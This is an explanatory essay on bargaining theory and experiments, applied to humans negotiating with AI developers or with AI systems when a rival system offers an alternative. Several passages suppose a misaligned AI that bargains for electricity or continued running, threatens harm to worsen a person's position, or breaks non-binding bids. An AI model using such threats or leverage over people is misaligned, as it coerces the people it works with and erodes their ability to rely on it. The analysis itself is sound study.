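# When a rival AI system gives humans a real alternative in bargaining

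## How a walk-away option changes a bargain

A person who depends on a single AI system for some piece of work more or less has to accept the terms available. If a second system appears that can do similar work, the terms for using the first may improve or stay the same. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory about how two parties divide a gain neither could get alone, gives a fairly exact account of when to expect each outcome. Economists worked out most of it in the 1980s while thinking about buyers and sellers or wage talks.

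A bargainer's *outside option* is what they would get by ending the talks and going elsewhere. Under the *outside option principle*, this option changes the deal only if it is worth more to them than the deal the two sides would reach without it. An option that meets this condition is *binding*. A second AI system that is merely decent may therefore not improve the deal for a person who could switch to it.

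People may be bargaining with a developer, the company that trains and sells an AI system, or with an AI system that has aims of its own. A bargain with a developer is an ordinary commercial one over price, usage limits or what the company may do with a customer's data. With an AI system, the worry is usually that it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might need electricity, repairs or permission to keep running, and people might want honest work from it, so the two sides would have something to bargain over. The arithmetic of the bargain is the same with either party, but what they want and how far anyone can rely on their promises may be very different.

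### Offers, refusals and patience

Most of this work starts from a game that Rubinstein analysed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players have to agree on how to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no last round, and players are not bound by their own refused offers. They have a reason to agree because delay leaves them worse off. In the simplest version, a share that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction *d* of the same share today. This fraction, called the discount factor, is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient player.

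Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, introduces the game to students through short versions, where the logic is easiest to see. With one round, a responder who refuses gets nothing, so the proposer can keep practically everything. With two rounds, a responder who refuses makes the final offer and can take the whole pie, but the delay reduces its value to *d*. The first proposer therefore has to offer *d* and keeps 1 − *d*. If there are 100 units to divide and *d* is 0.9, the first proposer keeps 100 with one round, 10 with two, 91 with three and about 18 with four. The player who makes the final offer does well in these short games. As more rounds are added, the first proposer's share varies less and approaches about 52.6.

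When there is no last round, a shortcut gives the same figure. If the proposer's share is *x*, a responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The current proposer has to leave the responder exactly that much, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). The responder gets *d*/(1 + *d*). Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if both players' plans have to make sense at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach (game theorists call this subgame-perfect equilibrium). The players agree immediately because the first offer is worth as much to the responder as holding out.

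With very patient players, the two shares both approach one half, and the small advantage of going first disappears. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the general formula, which also covers players with unequal patience. A proposer with discount factor *d*₁ facing a responder with *d*₂ gets a share of (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). If the rounds follow each other quickly, the split depends only on how fast each side loses value to delay, relative to the other. A person who loses value nine times as fast as the AI system they are bargaining with gets 10 units out of 100. A customer with a deadline next week would be in a similar position when bargaining with a developer who has thousands of other customers.

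If each side loses a fixed sum per round of delay instead of a percentage, the result is even harsher. Suppose the AI loses 1 unit per round and the person loses 2. If the AI makes the opening offer, it keeps all 100 units, and if the person makes it, the person keeps only 1. A small difference in the loss from delay decides almost the entire split. So the deal a person would get without a rival may be far from even, and that is the deal a rival has to beat.

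### Adding somewhere else to go

Now suppose the responder can also refuse an offer, leave for good and collect an amount *b* elsewhere. If both players have the same discount factor *d* and *b* is less than the whole pie, the responder gets the larger of *b* and *d*/(1 + *d*), the responder's share in the game without an exit. The result is in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, and *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) covers the same family of models with full proofs.

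Many people would instead guess the rule *split-the-difference*, in which each side first gets the value of its alternative and the two then share the rest equally. It comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 solution to the bargaining problem reduces to this rule when the two sides are dividing money, care only about the amount and have equal bargaining power. The two rules give very different figures. Suppose a person and an AI system (or its developer) are dividing 100 units. Both sides are equally patient, the rounds are so short that *d* is practically 1, and the AI side has no alternative.

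| Worth of the person's outside option | Person's share, outside option principle | Person's share, split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| more than 100 | talks end, person leaves | talks end, person leaves |

The first AI offers 50 to the person whose second system is worth 30, and the person demands 65 and threatens to leave. If the AI refuses to move, the person gets 50 by staying and only 30 by leaving, so they have no reason to carry out the threat. An AI that can work this out has no reason to raise its offer. The person's threat is therefore not a *credible threat to leave*, which is one the bargainer would want to carry out if refused.

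At 60 the threat to leave is credible, because 60 is more than 50. The AI now has to offer at least 60 or lose the deal. It does not have to offer more, because the person would do slightly worse by refusing 60 and holding out for something like 80. Suppose *d* is 0.99 and the person refuses. In the next round the person proposes, and the AI knows that if it refuses, it can settle for 40 a round later, which is worth 39.6 to it. The most the person can get is therefore 60.4, which is worth about 59.8 a round earlier. Since holding out loses a little and leaving gains nothing, the person accepts the 60. The option sets a minimum for the person's share but does not raise the share above that minimum.

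If the second system is worth more to the person than the whole 100, no offer from the first can match it and the person should leave. Talks can also fail when neither side's alternative is worth more than 100. For example, the person might be able to get 60 elsewhere, while the developer could get 55 by giving the same scarce computing capacity to another customer. Those alternatives total 115, so no split of 100 can give both sides as much as they would get by walking away.

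How much an option must be worth to bind depends on what the person would get without it. If the AI is so patient that the person would get only 10, an option worth 20 binds and doubles the person's share. The same option would be useless to someone who could get 50 without it. A mediocre rival may therefore greatly help people in a very weak position without helping those in a middling one.

The two right-hand columns of the table reflect a real dispute. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, complained that legal scholars routinely split the difference in cases where they should not. He gives a simplified version of an Oklahoma case in which a mining company had promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. Doing so would cost the company $30,000 and is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. If a court orders the work, the farmer can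 agree to waive it for a payment. Two earlier scholars had split the $22,000 difference and arrived at a payment of $19,000. Wickelgren's answer is $8,000, because once the company has offered that much, the farmer gains nothing by insisting on the topsoil, and after the company has moved the soil there is nothing left to negotiate.

Laboratory evidence points the same way. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that the principle predicted bargains well compared with the conventional method. The theory was less settled than the table may suggest. The survey of the same year notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, using a bargaining model that was not strictly comparable, and it calls for more research. The principle has since become standard. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside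 Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) describe it as intuitively appealing and widely applied. They also point out that the early models took the value of the option as given, which is a simplification whenever humans must bargain with the rival too.

### The moment of leaving

The formula depends on the person being able to leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. That is reasonable for a face-to-face negotiation, where a seller can still call out a better price as the customer heads for the door.

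The economist Avner Shaked studied bargaining in which a person can also leave right after the other side refuses their offer, as in fast markets where people close deals by telephone. A bargainer can then threaten to end the talks if the other side refuses an offer. Shaked found that this threat is believable in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer gives a single answer. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* has a similar result for a worker who goes to an employer with a better offer in hand and can quit after any refusal, whoever made the proposal. If both are patient enough, any wage from the outside offer up to the entire surplus is possible, and sometimes the worker quits. In the 100-unit example, a person with an option worth 60 might get anything from 60 to 100.

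Which version fits an AI system seems to depend on how quickly the user can leave. Wickelgren thought that the face-to-face assumption might not hold as well when people negotiate by phone or computer, but that it held for most legal disputes, because going to court takes time and the other side can call back with a new offer in the meantime. Someone who only has to open another browser tab can leave in a second, but when a firm has to move its data, rewrite its software and retrain its staff, the developer has weeks to improve its offer. The standard formula is probably the better guide for any substantial move, though it may understate what a person can get when leaving is instantaneous.

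### Using the rival without leaving

A bargainer can often benefit from the second system during talks with the first, unlike in the cases so far, where the benefit comes only after the talks end. For example, a firm in dispute with one developer may be able to run part of its work on another developer's model while the dispute goes on. The second system is then an *inside option*, meaning what a bargainer gets while the talks go on without agreement.

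Wickelgren explains the difference between inside and outside options with the sale of a house. The owner can enjoy living in the house while haggling with a buyer, which makes living there an inside option. An offer from another buyer is an outside option, because the owner must break off with the first buyer to collect the money. In every round, living in the house makes the owner less anxious to settle, whether or not anyone makes a threat. The second buyer's offer has an effect only if the owner would take it.

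In the model, an inside option moves the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if both stay at the table but never agree. In the 100-unit example, suppose that using the weaker second system throughout a dispute that never ended would be worth 30 in total to the person. The person then has 30 without any deal, and the AI has nothing. Only the other 70 depends on agreement and shrinks with delay, so the two sides are in effect playing Rubinstein's original game over 70 units. If they are equally patient, each takes 35 of the 70, and the person ends up with 65.

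So the same system, worth 30 in both cases, adds 15 units to the person's share if the person can use it during the dispute and nothing if the person has to leave first. Split-the-difference is the right rule for inside options, but it is a mistake to apply it to outside options. For anyone negotiating with a developer, the right to use a competitor's system at the same time may be worth more than the competitor's quality would suggest, and giving up that right in an exclusivity clause may be a bigger loss.

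The calculation also has to include what the other side gets during the dispute. Binmore and colleagues note in their survey that the relevant figures in a strike are what both parties receive while it lasts. If the developer keeps collecting fees worth 30 under the old contract, each side gets 30 during the dispute. They then split the remaining 40 equally, so the person gets 50 again.

A bargainer may hold both kinds of option at once. Wickelgren imagines a mine that has to deliver coal every month at a loss of 10 to a buyer who gains 2 from each delivery. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the endless stream of deliveries costs the mine 100 and benefits the buyer 20. The deliveries continue while the two negotiate an end to the contract, so they set the disagreement point, and if the two split the difference, the mine pays 60 to get out. The mine also has an outside option, which is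 to stop delivering and pay damages of 80. Since paying 80 is worse for the mine than paying 60, this option has no effect on the settlement.

A second system can raise the person's share even when threatening to switch to it would not, because the talks might break down by accident. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two reasons for coming to terms, dislike of delay and fear of a breakdown that neither side chooses. For instance, a regulator might withdraw the first system from the market. If the person would then fall back on a second system worth 30, while the developer would get nothing, the fallback counts towards the disagreement point to a degree that depends on how likely the breakdown is. When breakdown is the main worry, the person's share comes close to 65. When the risk of breakdown per month equals the rate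 at which both sides lose value to delay, the fallback counts for half, so the disagreement point is 15 and the person gets 57.5.

### Threats and bluffs

An outside option is different from a threat. When a person with an outside option leaves, the other side loses only what it would have gained from the deal. A threat here means something that lowers the other side's disagreement point, so that it ends up worse off than it started if there is no deal. Suppose the person can make the AI lose 20 units it already has if they fail to agree. Agreement then leaves the two sides 120 units better off in total than disagreement. Each side gains 60, so the person gets 60 and the AI, starting from minus 20, gets 40.

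The person's share is the same 60 as with the better rival system, but the threat is less credible because carrying it out usually hurts the person who made it and gains them nothing. In Nash's 1953 model of threats, each side first binds itself to a particular action if the talks fail, and Binmore and colleagues stress that his conclusions depend on that commitment. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often make such commitments. If the person can't make one, the other side can dismiss the threat as bombast. Leaving for a better offer takes no commitment, because the person wants to do it anyway.

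Either side can also make threats. An AI system able to do harm could push the person's disagreement point below zero, leaving them worse off than nothing if no deal is reached. Switching to a second system would help against this only if it also put the person out of the first system's reach.

All of this assumes that each side knows what the other's option is worth. But a developer may have little idea how well a rival system performs on a particular customer's work, which leaves room for bluffing. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished tactical bluffing from plain deception about the facts, such as a buyer lying about his income. A customer who exaggerates a rival's quote is engaging in plain deception. An honest customer may also gain from the uncertainty, because a developer that does not know the value of the customer's alternative may offer more than it has to, to reduce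 the chance of a refusal.

Uncertainty does not always favour the holder of an option. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren constructed a special case in which having one makes a seller worse off. Buyers who value the good less would normally show it by delaying their reply. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, these buyers have less scope to stall. Buyers who value the good highly then cannot all accept at once, as they otherwise would, and this hurts the seller.

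### What a rival has to beat

The amount *b* in the formula is what the person would actually end up with after leaving, and a rival's advertised terms are only the start of that calculation. The rival may not deliver. And moving has a *switching cost*, which is everything lost by moving from one AI system to another, including time, money and quality of work. Write *v* for the rival's terms, *p* for the chance that the rival delivers them, *c* for the switching cost and *x* for the current offer. The rival gives the person a credible threat to leave only if

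*pv* − *c* > *x*.

Suppose the current offer is 50, which is also what the person would get with no rival around, and a second system promises 80. If the chance of delivery is 90 percent and moving costs 15, leaving is worth 72 − 15, or 57. The option binds, and the first side has to raise its offer to 57, though not to anything near 80. If the chance of delivery is only 75 percent, leaving is worth 45 and the offer stays at 50. (This counts a broken promise as worth nothing. If the person could salvage something afterwards, that belongs on the left-hand side as well, and if the current offer is itself doubtful then *x* needs the same discount.)

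A developer can keep its terms without matching a rival's price as long as it keeps the switching cost, *c*, high, for example with long contracts or file formats that work nowhere else. The switching cost is often the first number to check when bargaining with a company, but *p* is more likely to be the first when bargaining with a misaligned AI while a second AI system offers itself as the alternative.

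## The 1989 outside option experiment and later tests

The outside option principle assumes that both sides think several moves ahead and expect each other to do the same. People do not always reason this way, so economists have tested the principle in laboratories, where they can give a bargainer an option of known value and see whether the deal changes.

In the 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues, subjects received their options at random and could leave only when answering an offer. The results favoured the outside option principle over split-the-difference. The most useful cases for comparing the two rules are options that are valuable but do not bind, like the option worth 30 in the 100-unit example, because only split-the-difference gives the holder anything extra for them. The test shows which of the two rules comes closer to the observed settlements, and the closer rule may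 still fail to predict many of them.

### A replication in Oslo

Three decades later, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues ran a similar game with more extreme options, reported in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*. Students at BI Norwegian Business School bargained in pairs over 80 units of experimental money. Each had an outside option worth 20 or 60 units and knew the value of the other's. After every refusal, the sum to be divided and both options shrank by 10 percent. Only the responder could leave, which gave the responder their own option and the proposer nothing. Each of the 136 students in this part of the study played six games, with partners drawn at random.

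The researchers also tested whether it matters how people get their options. In some sessions they assigned the options at random. In others the students first spent ten minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, without knowing what kind of game would follow, and the half who did better got the options worth 60. People tend to feel entitled to what they have worked for, and falling short of it may hurt them more than an equal gain would please them, which economists call loss aversion. Brekke and colleagues added loss aversion to Rubinstein's game and proved that it changes nothing when people measure their losses from their outside option, because a player who can always take that option never has to accept less.

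The table shows the responder's average share of the money that remained when a game ended. The split-the-difference column treats both players' options as disagreement payoffs.

| Responder's option | Proposer's option | Outside option principle | Split-the-difference | Result, random options | Result, earned options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 47.4% | 50% | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| 20 | 60 | 25% | 25% | 51.5% | 41.6% |
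| 60 | 20 | 75% | 75% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 60 | 75% | no deal | 74.5% | 71.3% |

When both players had options worth 20, responders got almost exactly what they would get in theory with no options at all. Responders with options worth 60 got 70 to 75 percent, again close to the prediction. Earned and random options did not differ significantly in any of the four pairings. (These averages include games in which the responder left, but Brekke and colleagues got similar results without them.)

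This supports the principle but does little to show whether it predicts better than split-the-difference, because the two rules give nearly the same figures in three of the four pairings. The figures would have differed clearly if only one side had had an option, as in the 100-unit example.

Both rules also fail badly when the responder has an outside option of 20 and the proposer has one of 60. A responder who refuses the opening offer must then make an offer to someone who can walk away with 54 of the remaining 72 units, so the responder can keep at most 18. Settling for 20 straight away, a quarter of the money, would be better, and a proposer who understands this has no reason to offer more. Yet responders in this position got between 42 and 52 percent, which was not significantly different from what they got when the proposer's option was only 20.

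One possible reason is that proposers could not use their option immediately. They had to wait for a refusal and then turn down the counteroffer, and many may not have planned that far ahead, or may have preferred a roughly even split. A customer who can't switch to an alternative until the next contract renewal could have similar trouble using it to get better terms today.

### Deals that fall through

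In the Oslo game, responders took their outside option in 26 percent of the games with random options and 41 percent of those with earned ones. In theory none should have, since the proposer does better by matching the option. Brekke and colleagues speculate that people who have earned an option feel more entitled to use it. A responder who left in the first round with 20 units forfeited 60 that the pair could have shared.

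Some students made the opposite mistake and accepted less than they could have got by leaving. A responder with an option worth 60 could always leave with 75 percent, but these responders averaged 70 percent.

Even more deals may fall through if neither side can hear the other's offer before deciding. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995) studied a game in which one player claims a share of a cake while the other simultaneously makes a claim or opts out for a fixed payment. If the second player opts out, the first gets nothing. If both make claims that total less than the cake, each gets their claim plus half the remainder. If the claims total more than the cake, both get nothing. Second players often made a claim when the payment for opting out was small, and often opted out when it was larger.

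If the cake is 100 and the payment is 60, the second player can gain from staying only if the first claims less than 40, which the second player cannot check. Staying might bring less than 60, or nothing if the two claims total more than 100. With a payment of 10, the second player has much more to gain from staying and little to lose.

Theories in which people reach efficient deals predict that the second player stays in. Binmore and colleagues argue that people learn by trial and error to secure a large share more effectively than they learn to leave enough for the other side. A failed deal mainly hurts the first player, since the second still collects the payment. A firm that has to sign with a new AI provider before hearing its current developer's best offer is in a similar position to the second player. It may leave, and the developer may lose the account, even though a deal would have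 suited both of them.

*Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining* (Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2017) used a game with a single offer. If the responder refused it, both players got their outside options. Proposers and responders both gradually demanded more as their own outside options grew. Refusals became more likely when the two options were very unequal.

A gradual rise is consistent with the principle, even though small options can have no effect under it. A responder who cannot make a counteroffer would get practically nothing without an option, so in this game even a small option binds, and the offer should rise with it. It is harder to explain why proposers asked for more when their own fallback was larger, since the size of that fallback does not affect what a responder who cares only about money will accept.

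Neither self-interest nor a dislike of unequal outcomes predicted these results well. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues found more support for Reinhard Selten's idea that people divide things according to some standard of equity, though their subjects applied such standards inconsistently and in their own favour. One standard the researchers considered was split-the-difference, which gives each side the value of its outside option plus half of what remains. People can use this rule to argue that a division is fair even in a game where it is a poor guide to strategy.

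### The pull of an equal split

All these games have strict rules about who may make an offer and when, but most real negotiations are looser. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, therefore gave pairs of participants five minutes to chat and exchange proposals freely. The 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo ran virtual chicken farms. Each pair had 150 hens to divide, and the experimenters bought the eggs for real money. The researchers varied how many eggs each farmer's hens laid, how heavily production was taxed and how many hens each farmer would get if the talks failed, creating twelve situations in all. An on-screen simulator showed what both participants would earn from any division.

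The most common agreement gave both players equal earnings. Agreements that matched the outside option principle for equally patient players, which Navarro and Veszteg call deal-me-out, were almost as common. Of all the rules, deal-me-out was closest on average to the agreements people made. The Nash solution, which economists use far more often, did poorly.

In five of the twelve situations, an equal division gave one player less than they would have had without an agreement. A significant fraction of pairs still chose it. This became rare only where the player would have had to give up 62 percent or more of what they would otherwise have had. In the other situations the sacrifice was at most 44 percent, so we can't tell from this design where between those figures people start to refuse. Someone with an option worth 60 who accepts 50 gives up only about 17 percent. Quite a few people might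 do that, even though in theory they should insist on 60.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, also found that, overall, subjects responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. Subjects earned their fallback payoffs and bargained either freely or by making simultaneous claims. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was worth more than half the amount being divided. Anbarci and Feltovich call this weak response a recurring puzzle in such experiments.

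The outside option principle's good record may therefore owe less to strategic reasoning than it seems to. Someone who thinks an equal split is fair, and makes an exception only for a partner who would otherwise leave, will often reach the same deal as a strategic bargainer. They would reach different deals if one side were much more patient. In theory, even a small outside option would then help the impatient side, but it would make no difference between people who were going to split equally anyway. In Oslo both players lost 10 percent with every refusal, and in Paris and Tokyo both faced the same five-minute deadline, so these experiments cannot show which prediction would hold.

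The participants also seemed to want equal amounts of money when they could observe each other's earnings. This conflicts with the Nash solution, which is unaffected by the units in which a player's payoff is measured. Under that solution, doubling the number of eggs that one farmer's hens lay should not by itself change how the pair divide the hens. Many economists who model wages as the result of bargaining like the Nash solution because it gives the same answer in terms of pay, hours or satisfaction. Navarro and Veszteg warn that such models could give very different results under an equal-division rule.

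A customer usually cannot see how much a developer earns from their account, so they cannot easily ask for an equal share of the gain. With an AI system that has its own aims, it is not clear what an equal share would be if the AI gets electricity and the human gets honest work. The habit of splitting equally might have less influence in such bargaining, and the value of each side's alternative might have more. This is a guess based on experiments in which people bargained over money.

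People also bring up what they have put into a deal, even if they could not take it with them. In another part of the Oslo study, each player contributed 20 or 60 units to the pie and had an outside option worth nothing. Under standard theory, the contributions should not matter. When the proposer had contributed 60 and the responder 20, the responder got 41 percent if the contributions were random and 34 percent if the players had earned them, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Responders who had contributed 60 got no such advantage and received a little less than half.

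Brekke and colleagues suggest that proposers choose whichever standard suits them, favouring an equal split when the other player contributed more and a proportional split when they themselves did. A cautious responder may then give in because the proposer could walk out in the next round and leave both with nothing. In a pilot with no exit option, earning the larger contribution also made a difference for responders. A customer who has spent months fitting an AI system to their business may feel that the developer owes them better terms. If the Oslo result carries over, that feeling is more likely to influence the price when the customer makes the opening offer.

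The principle gives a decent first estimate of what human bargainers will get. Someone with an option worth 30 out of 100 can't count on getting much more than half. Someone with an option worth 60 can expect a better deal than they would get without it, though perhaps less than 60. There is also a real chance that the talks will collapse even though both sides would gain from agreeing.

### Language models as bargainers

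It is much less clear that the same estimate works for an AI system. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and if both of the others accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to trade with. The researchers then gave the models the same starting positions as the people. They also built agents that estimated the other players' values from their replies and proposed the trade with the largest expected gain.

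In the three-colour version, human groups achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain, and language models achieved up to 62 percent. Across the versions, GPT-4o did about as well as the people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The purpose-built agents reached 74 to 80 percent.

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals but bargained quite differently. People proposed trades that looked fair and met with more refusals. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left a lot for the other side, and the other models usually accepted them. The purpose-built agents made the most demanding proposals, which the others often rejected. So an AI system might be a soft or a very hard bargainer, depending on how its developers built it.

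A soft bargainer could give a customer good terms even without a rival. It might also settle for less than its outside option, as some of the students in Oslo did. The chip game cannot show whether this happens, because a player who made no trade kept their original chips in every version. The models also never bargained with a person, because each group consisted entirely of people or entirely of one kind of agent.

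An AI agent's instructions may matter as much as the model it runs on. Qian and colleagues describe an experimental marketplace run by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. A developer's sales agent told to protect the price might therefore respond to a rival offer very differently from one told to keep the customer.

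The most helpful comparison would have a current model divide 100 units with a person whose outside option is worth nothing, then 30, then 60. If the model reasons as the theory assumes, only the option worth 60 should raise its offer. If it has learned from human writing about negotiation to split the difference, its offer would rise each time the option improves, and the person could gain by mentioning even a mediocre rival.

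## A firm that can replace its worker: when the alternative must also be bargained with

In the experiments, a bargainer who left collected a known sum from the experimenter, but a person who turns to a second AI system has to reach a deal with that system or its developer, who would also like to keep as much as possible. The outside option is worth whatever the person would get from that second bargain, so we have to work that out before we can tell whether the option binds.

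When the alternative must also be bargained with, reasoning about wages can easily become circular. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, gives the example of business graduates whom both Wall Street and "Main Street" firms want to hire. When Wall Street asks why it should pay a certain wage, the graduates answer that Main Street pays it, and when Main Street asks, they answer that Wall Street does. Each wage is justified only by the other, so this reasoning could support almost any wage.

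Talamàs breaks the circle by letting each person claim the most they could get from an ordinary bargain with some partner without using their own alternatives, provided the partner gets at least as much as they could elsewhere. He proves that this rule determines everyone's share in a market where people of every type are always looking for partners. In his example, a chef and a maître d' can earn 100 together, a chef and a manager 80, a cook and a maître d' 60, and a cook and a manager 50. If waiting carries almost no risk, chefs and maîtres d' get 50 each. A manager who wants a chef has to match that 50 and keeps 30. The manager can then insist on 30 from a cook as well, which leaves the cook with 20.

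Now suppose a person can create 100 units with the best AI system and 70 with a weaker one, and would split the gain evenly with either if it were the only one available. The person gets 50 from the best system. The weaker system on its own would give the person 35, which is too little to improve that deal. It would have to offer 50 to win the person over, but it would do so only because the best system already gives that much, so the person can't use the offer to get more than 50 from the best system.

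In this kind of market, small changes pass from the most productive partnerships down to the less productive ones, but not back up. If the weaker system improved from 70 to 80, the person would still get 50. If the best one improved from 100 to 110, the person would get 55 from it, and the weaker one would have to match that. (In Talamàs's example each person can join only one venture, while an AI system can often serve many people at once.)

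### Waiting for a replacement

*Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Shaked and Sutton, 1984) studies a case in which only one side can switch. A firm bargains with a worker, the insider, and unemployed outsiders are available, but some friction makes it hard to replace the insider with one of them. If the friction is a delay, the wage is fairly easy to calculate.

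Suppose the firm and the insider have 100 units to divide. They take turns making offers as in Rubinstein's game, starting with the firm, and each round of delay reduces the value of the 100 units by 10 percent. After a set number of rounds, the firm can replace the insider with an equally productive outsider and start bargaining again under the same rules. The replaced insider gets nothing.

If the firm can switch after a single refusal, the worker never gets to make an offer and has to accept practically nothing. If the firm has to wait three rounds, it makes the last offer before it can switch, so until then the two are in effect playing the three-round version of Rubinstein's game. The firm, as first proposer, keeps 91, and the worker accepts the remaining 9.

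If the discount factor is *d* and the wait is *T* rounds, where *T* is odd, working back from the last offer gives the worker a share of (*d* − *d*ᵀ)/(1 + *d*).

| Rounds before the firm can switch | Wage out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 16.3 |
| 11 | 30.9 |
| the firm can never switch | 47.4 |

If the rounds are very short, the wage is about half of what the firm and the insider would together lose by waiting for the replacement. If waiting would destroy 10 percent of a gain of 100, for example, the insider gets about 5. An outsider would take the job for less, but the firm has no reason to hire one, because it would have to wait first, and the outsider could hold out for the same wage once they began bargaining. Unemployment can therefore be involuntary even though the firm is free to replace its workers.

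The result depends on the firm making the last offer before it can switch workers. Suppose instead that it can switch only after turning down an offer from its current worker, for example after two rounds. The firm then makes the next offer whether it switches or stays, so switching gains it nothing, and the wage is 47.4, the same as if there were no outsiders.

A person choosing between AI systems is in the firm's position, and the AI systems are the workers. A company that could have a second system running within a month should get good terms from the first, if it can make a final offer and leave if that offer is refused. The comparison is weaker when the second system is worse at the job, or when switching involves more than a delay. The AI may also have alternatives, whereas the workers in this model have no other employer. For example, a misaligned AI that needs someone to keep its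 servers running might find another person willing to do it. And most people who subscribe to an AI system never make an offer, but only decide whether to pay a set price.

### When the seller names the price

Shoppers are in much the same position in Diamond (1971), *A Model of Price Adjustment*. Many identical shops sell the same good, and every shop sets a new price each period. A shopper visits one shop per period, learns its price only by going in, and then buys or tries another shop in the next period. Diamond proved that prices rise to the level that maximises the shops' joint profits, the price a monopolist would charge, rather than falling to cost.

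Suppose an AI system is worth 100 to every customer and costs nothing to run. Two developers both charge 40, and a customer must spend 2 to find out the other developer's price. A customer of either developer expects switching to cost 42, the price of 40 plus the 2, and so will pay up to 42 to stay. Both developers can therefore raise their prices to 42. Once customers expect to pay 42 everywhere, they will pay up to 44 to stay. The price keeps rising in this way until it reaches 100, above which no customer would buy.

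At that point a developer would gain no customers by undercutting its rival and charging 90. The rival's customers would have to spend 2 to see the lower price, and they don't look because they expect to find 100. The developer would also lose 10 on each customer it already has, since they would have paid 100.

The price is the same whether looking costs 2 or 0.02. Adding another seller doesn't lower it either in Diamond's basic model, because the customers just spread across one more shop and each shop earns less. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Price Search* (2014) include the condition that a price quote must cost less than customers gain by buying at the monopoly price. Diamond's shoppers meet this condition because they can vary how much they buy, which leaves them some gain even at that price. In the example with a single purchase worth 100, the first quote has to be free, or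 nobody would ask for one.

Diamond warned that his result depends heavily on several assumptions. He expected that if a shop's share of customers depended on its past prices, the price would settle between the competitive and monopoly levels. A developer that wants a reputation for good value might therefore charge less than 100. Customers may also know something about prices before they start looking. *Competitive Prices in Markets with Search and Information Frictions* (Adam, 2001) modifies Diamond's model so that buyers can see the range of prices in different groups of firms and go to the best group.

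A published price list largely removes the problem for ordinary subscriptions. It helps a large customer less, because that customer may have to negotiate a discount privately or spend weeks testing a system to find out what a particular job would cost.

When AI systems differ, customers have a reason to look around that they lack with Diamond's identical shops, and their searching can restore some price competition. But differences can also weaken their position in a negotiation. *Ordered Bargaining*, a US Justice Department paper about a buyer who negotiates with suppliers in turn, links a stronger outside option to suppliers that are more alike and easier to visit. A customer who needs something that only one AI system does well gains little bargaining power from the others.

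### Bargaining after the move or bidding before it

Suppose a person bargaining with one AI system would get only 20 of 100 units, because the AI can wait much longer. A second system is just as good and just as patient, but the person loses 2 units by switching to it. The person can leave only after turning down an offer. If the second AI starts to bargain after the person has switched, it will also give the person 20. Leaving is therefore worth 18, so the first AI can continue to offer 20. Even if the person lost nothing by switching, leaving would bring only 20, and the first AI's offer would stay the same.

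Now suppose both AI systems have to make binding bids before the person commits to either. If the first bids 20, the second can bid 30 and keep 70, rather than lose the person and get nothing. The first then has a reason to bid more, and so on. The second stops at 100, where it gains nothing by winning. Moving costs the person 2, so a bid of 100 from the second AI is worth 98 to them, and the first AI can win by bidding 98 and keep 2.

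| Situation | Person's share |
|---|---|
| No second system | 20 |
| Equally good second system, bargaining after the move | 20 |
| Equally good second system, binding bids before the move | 98 |
| Second system that can create only 70, binding bids before the move | 68 |

The weaker system in the last row can bid no more than 70, which leaves the person 68 after moving. That is still more than three times what the person would get from the best system alone. So the order of events can matter more than the quality of the rival. (The 100 here is what the two sides gain from a deal. An AI that has less to gain from winning would stop bidding sooner.)

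The bids have to be binding, because otherwise the second AI could promise 90 and reopen the talks once the person has moved. A person who expects this will treat the promise as worth 18, the same as no promise. With a developer, a signed contract that fixes prices and usage limits can solve much of the problem, at least until it expires, but it is harder to see what would hold a misaligned AI to its bid.

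Having a second bidder ready may also cost money. Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, tested how people react when someone pays for an alternative purely to improve their bargaining position. A seller could spend 10 units on an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65. A buyer then made a single offer for dividing 100 units. A buyer who cared only about money would offer what the option was worth, or nothing if the seller had none, so a seller facing such a buyer should always have paid for the option.

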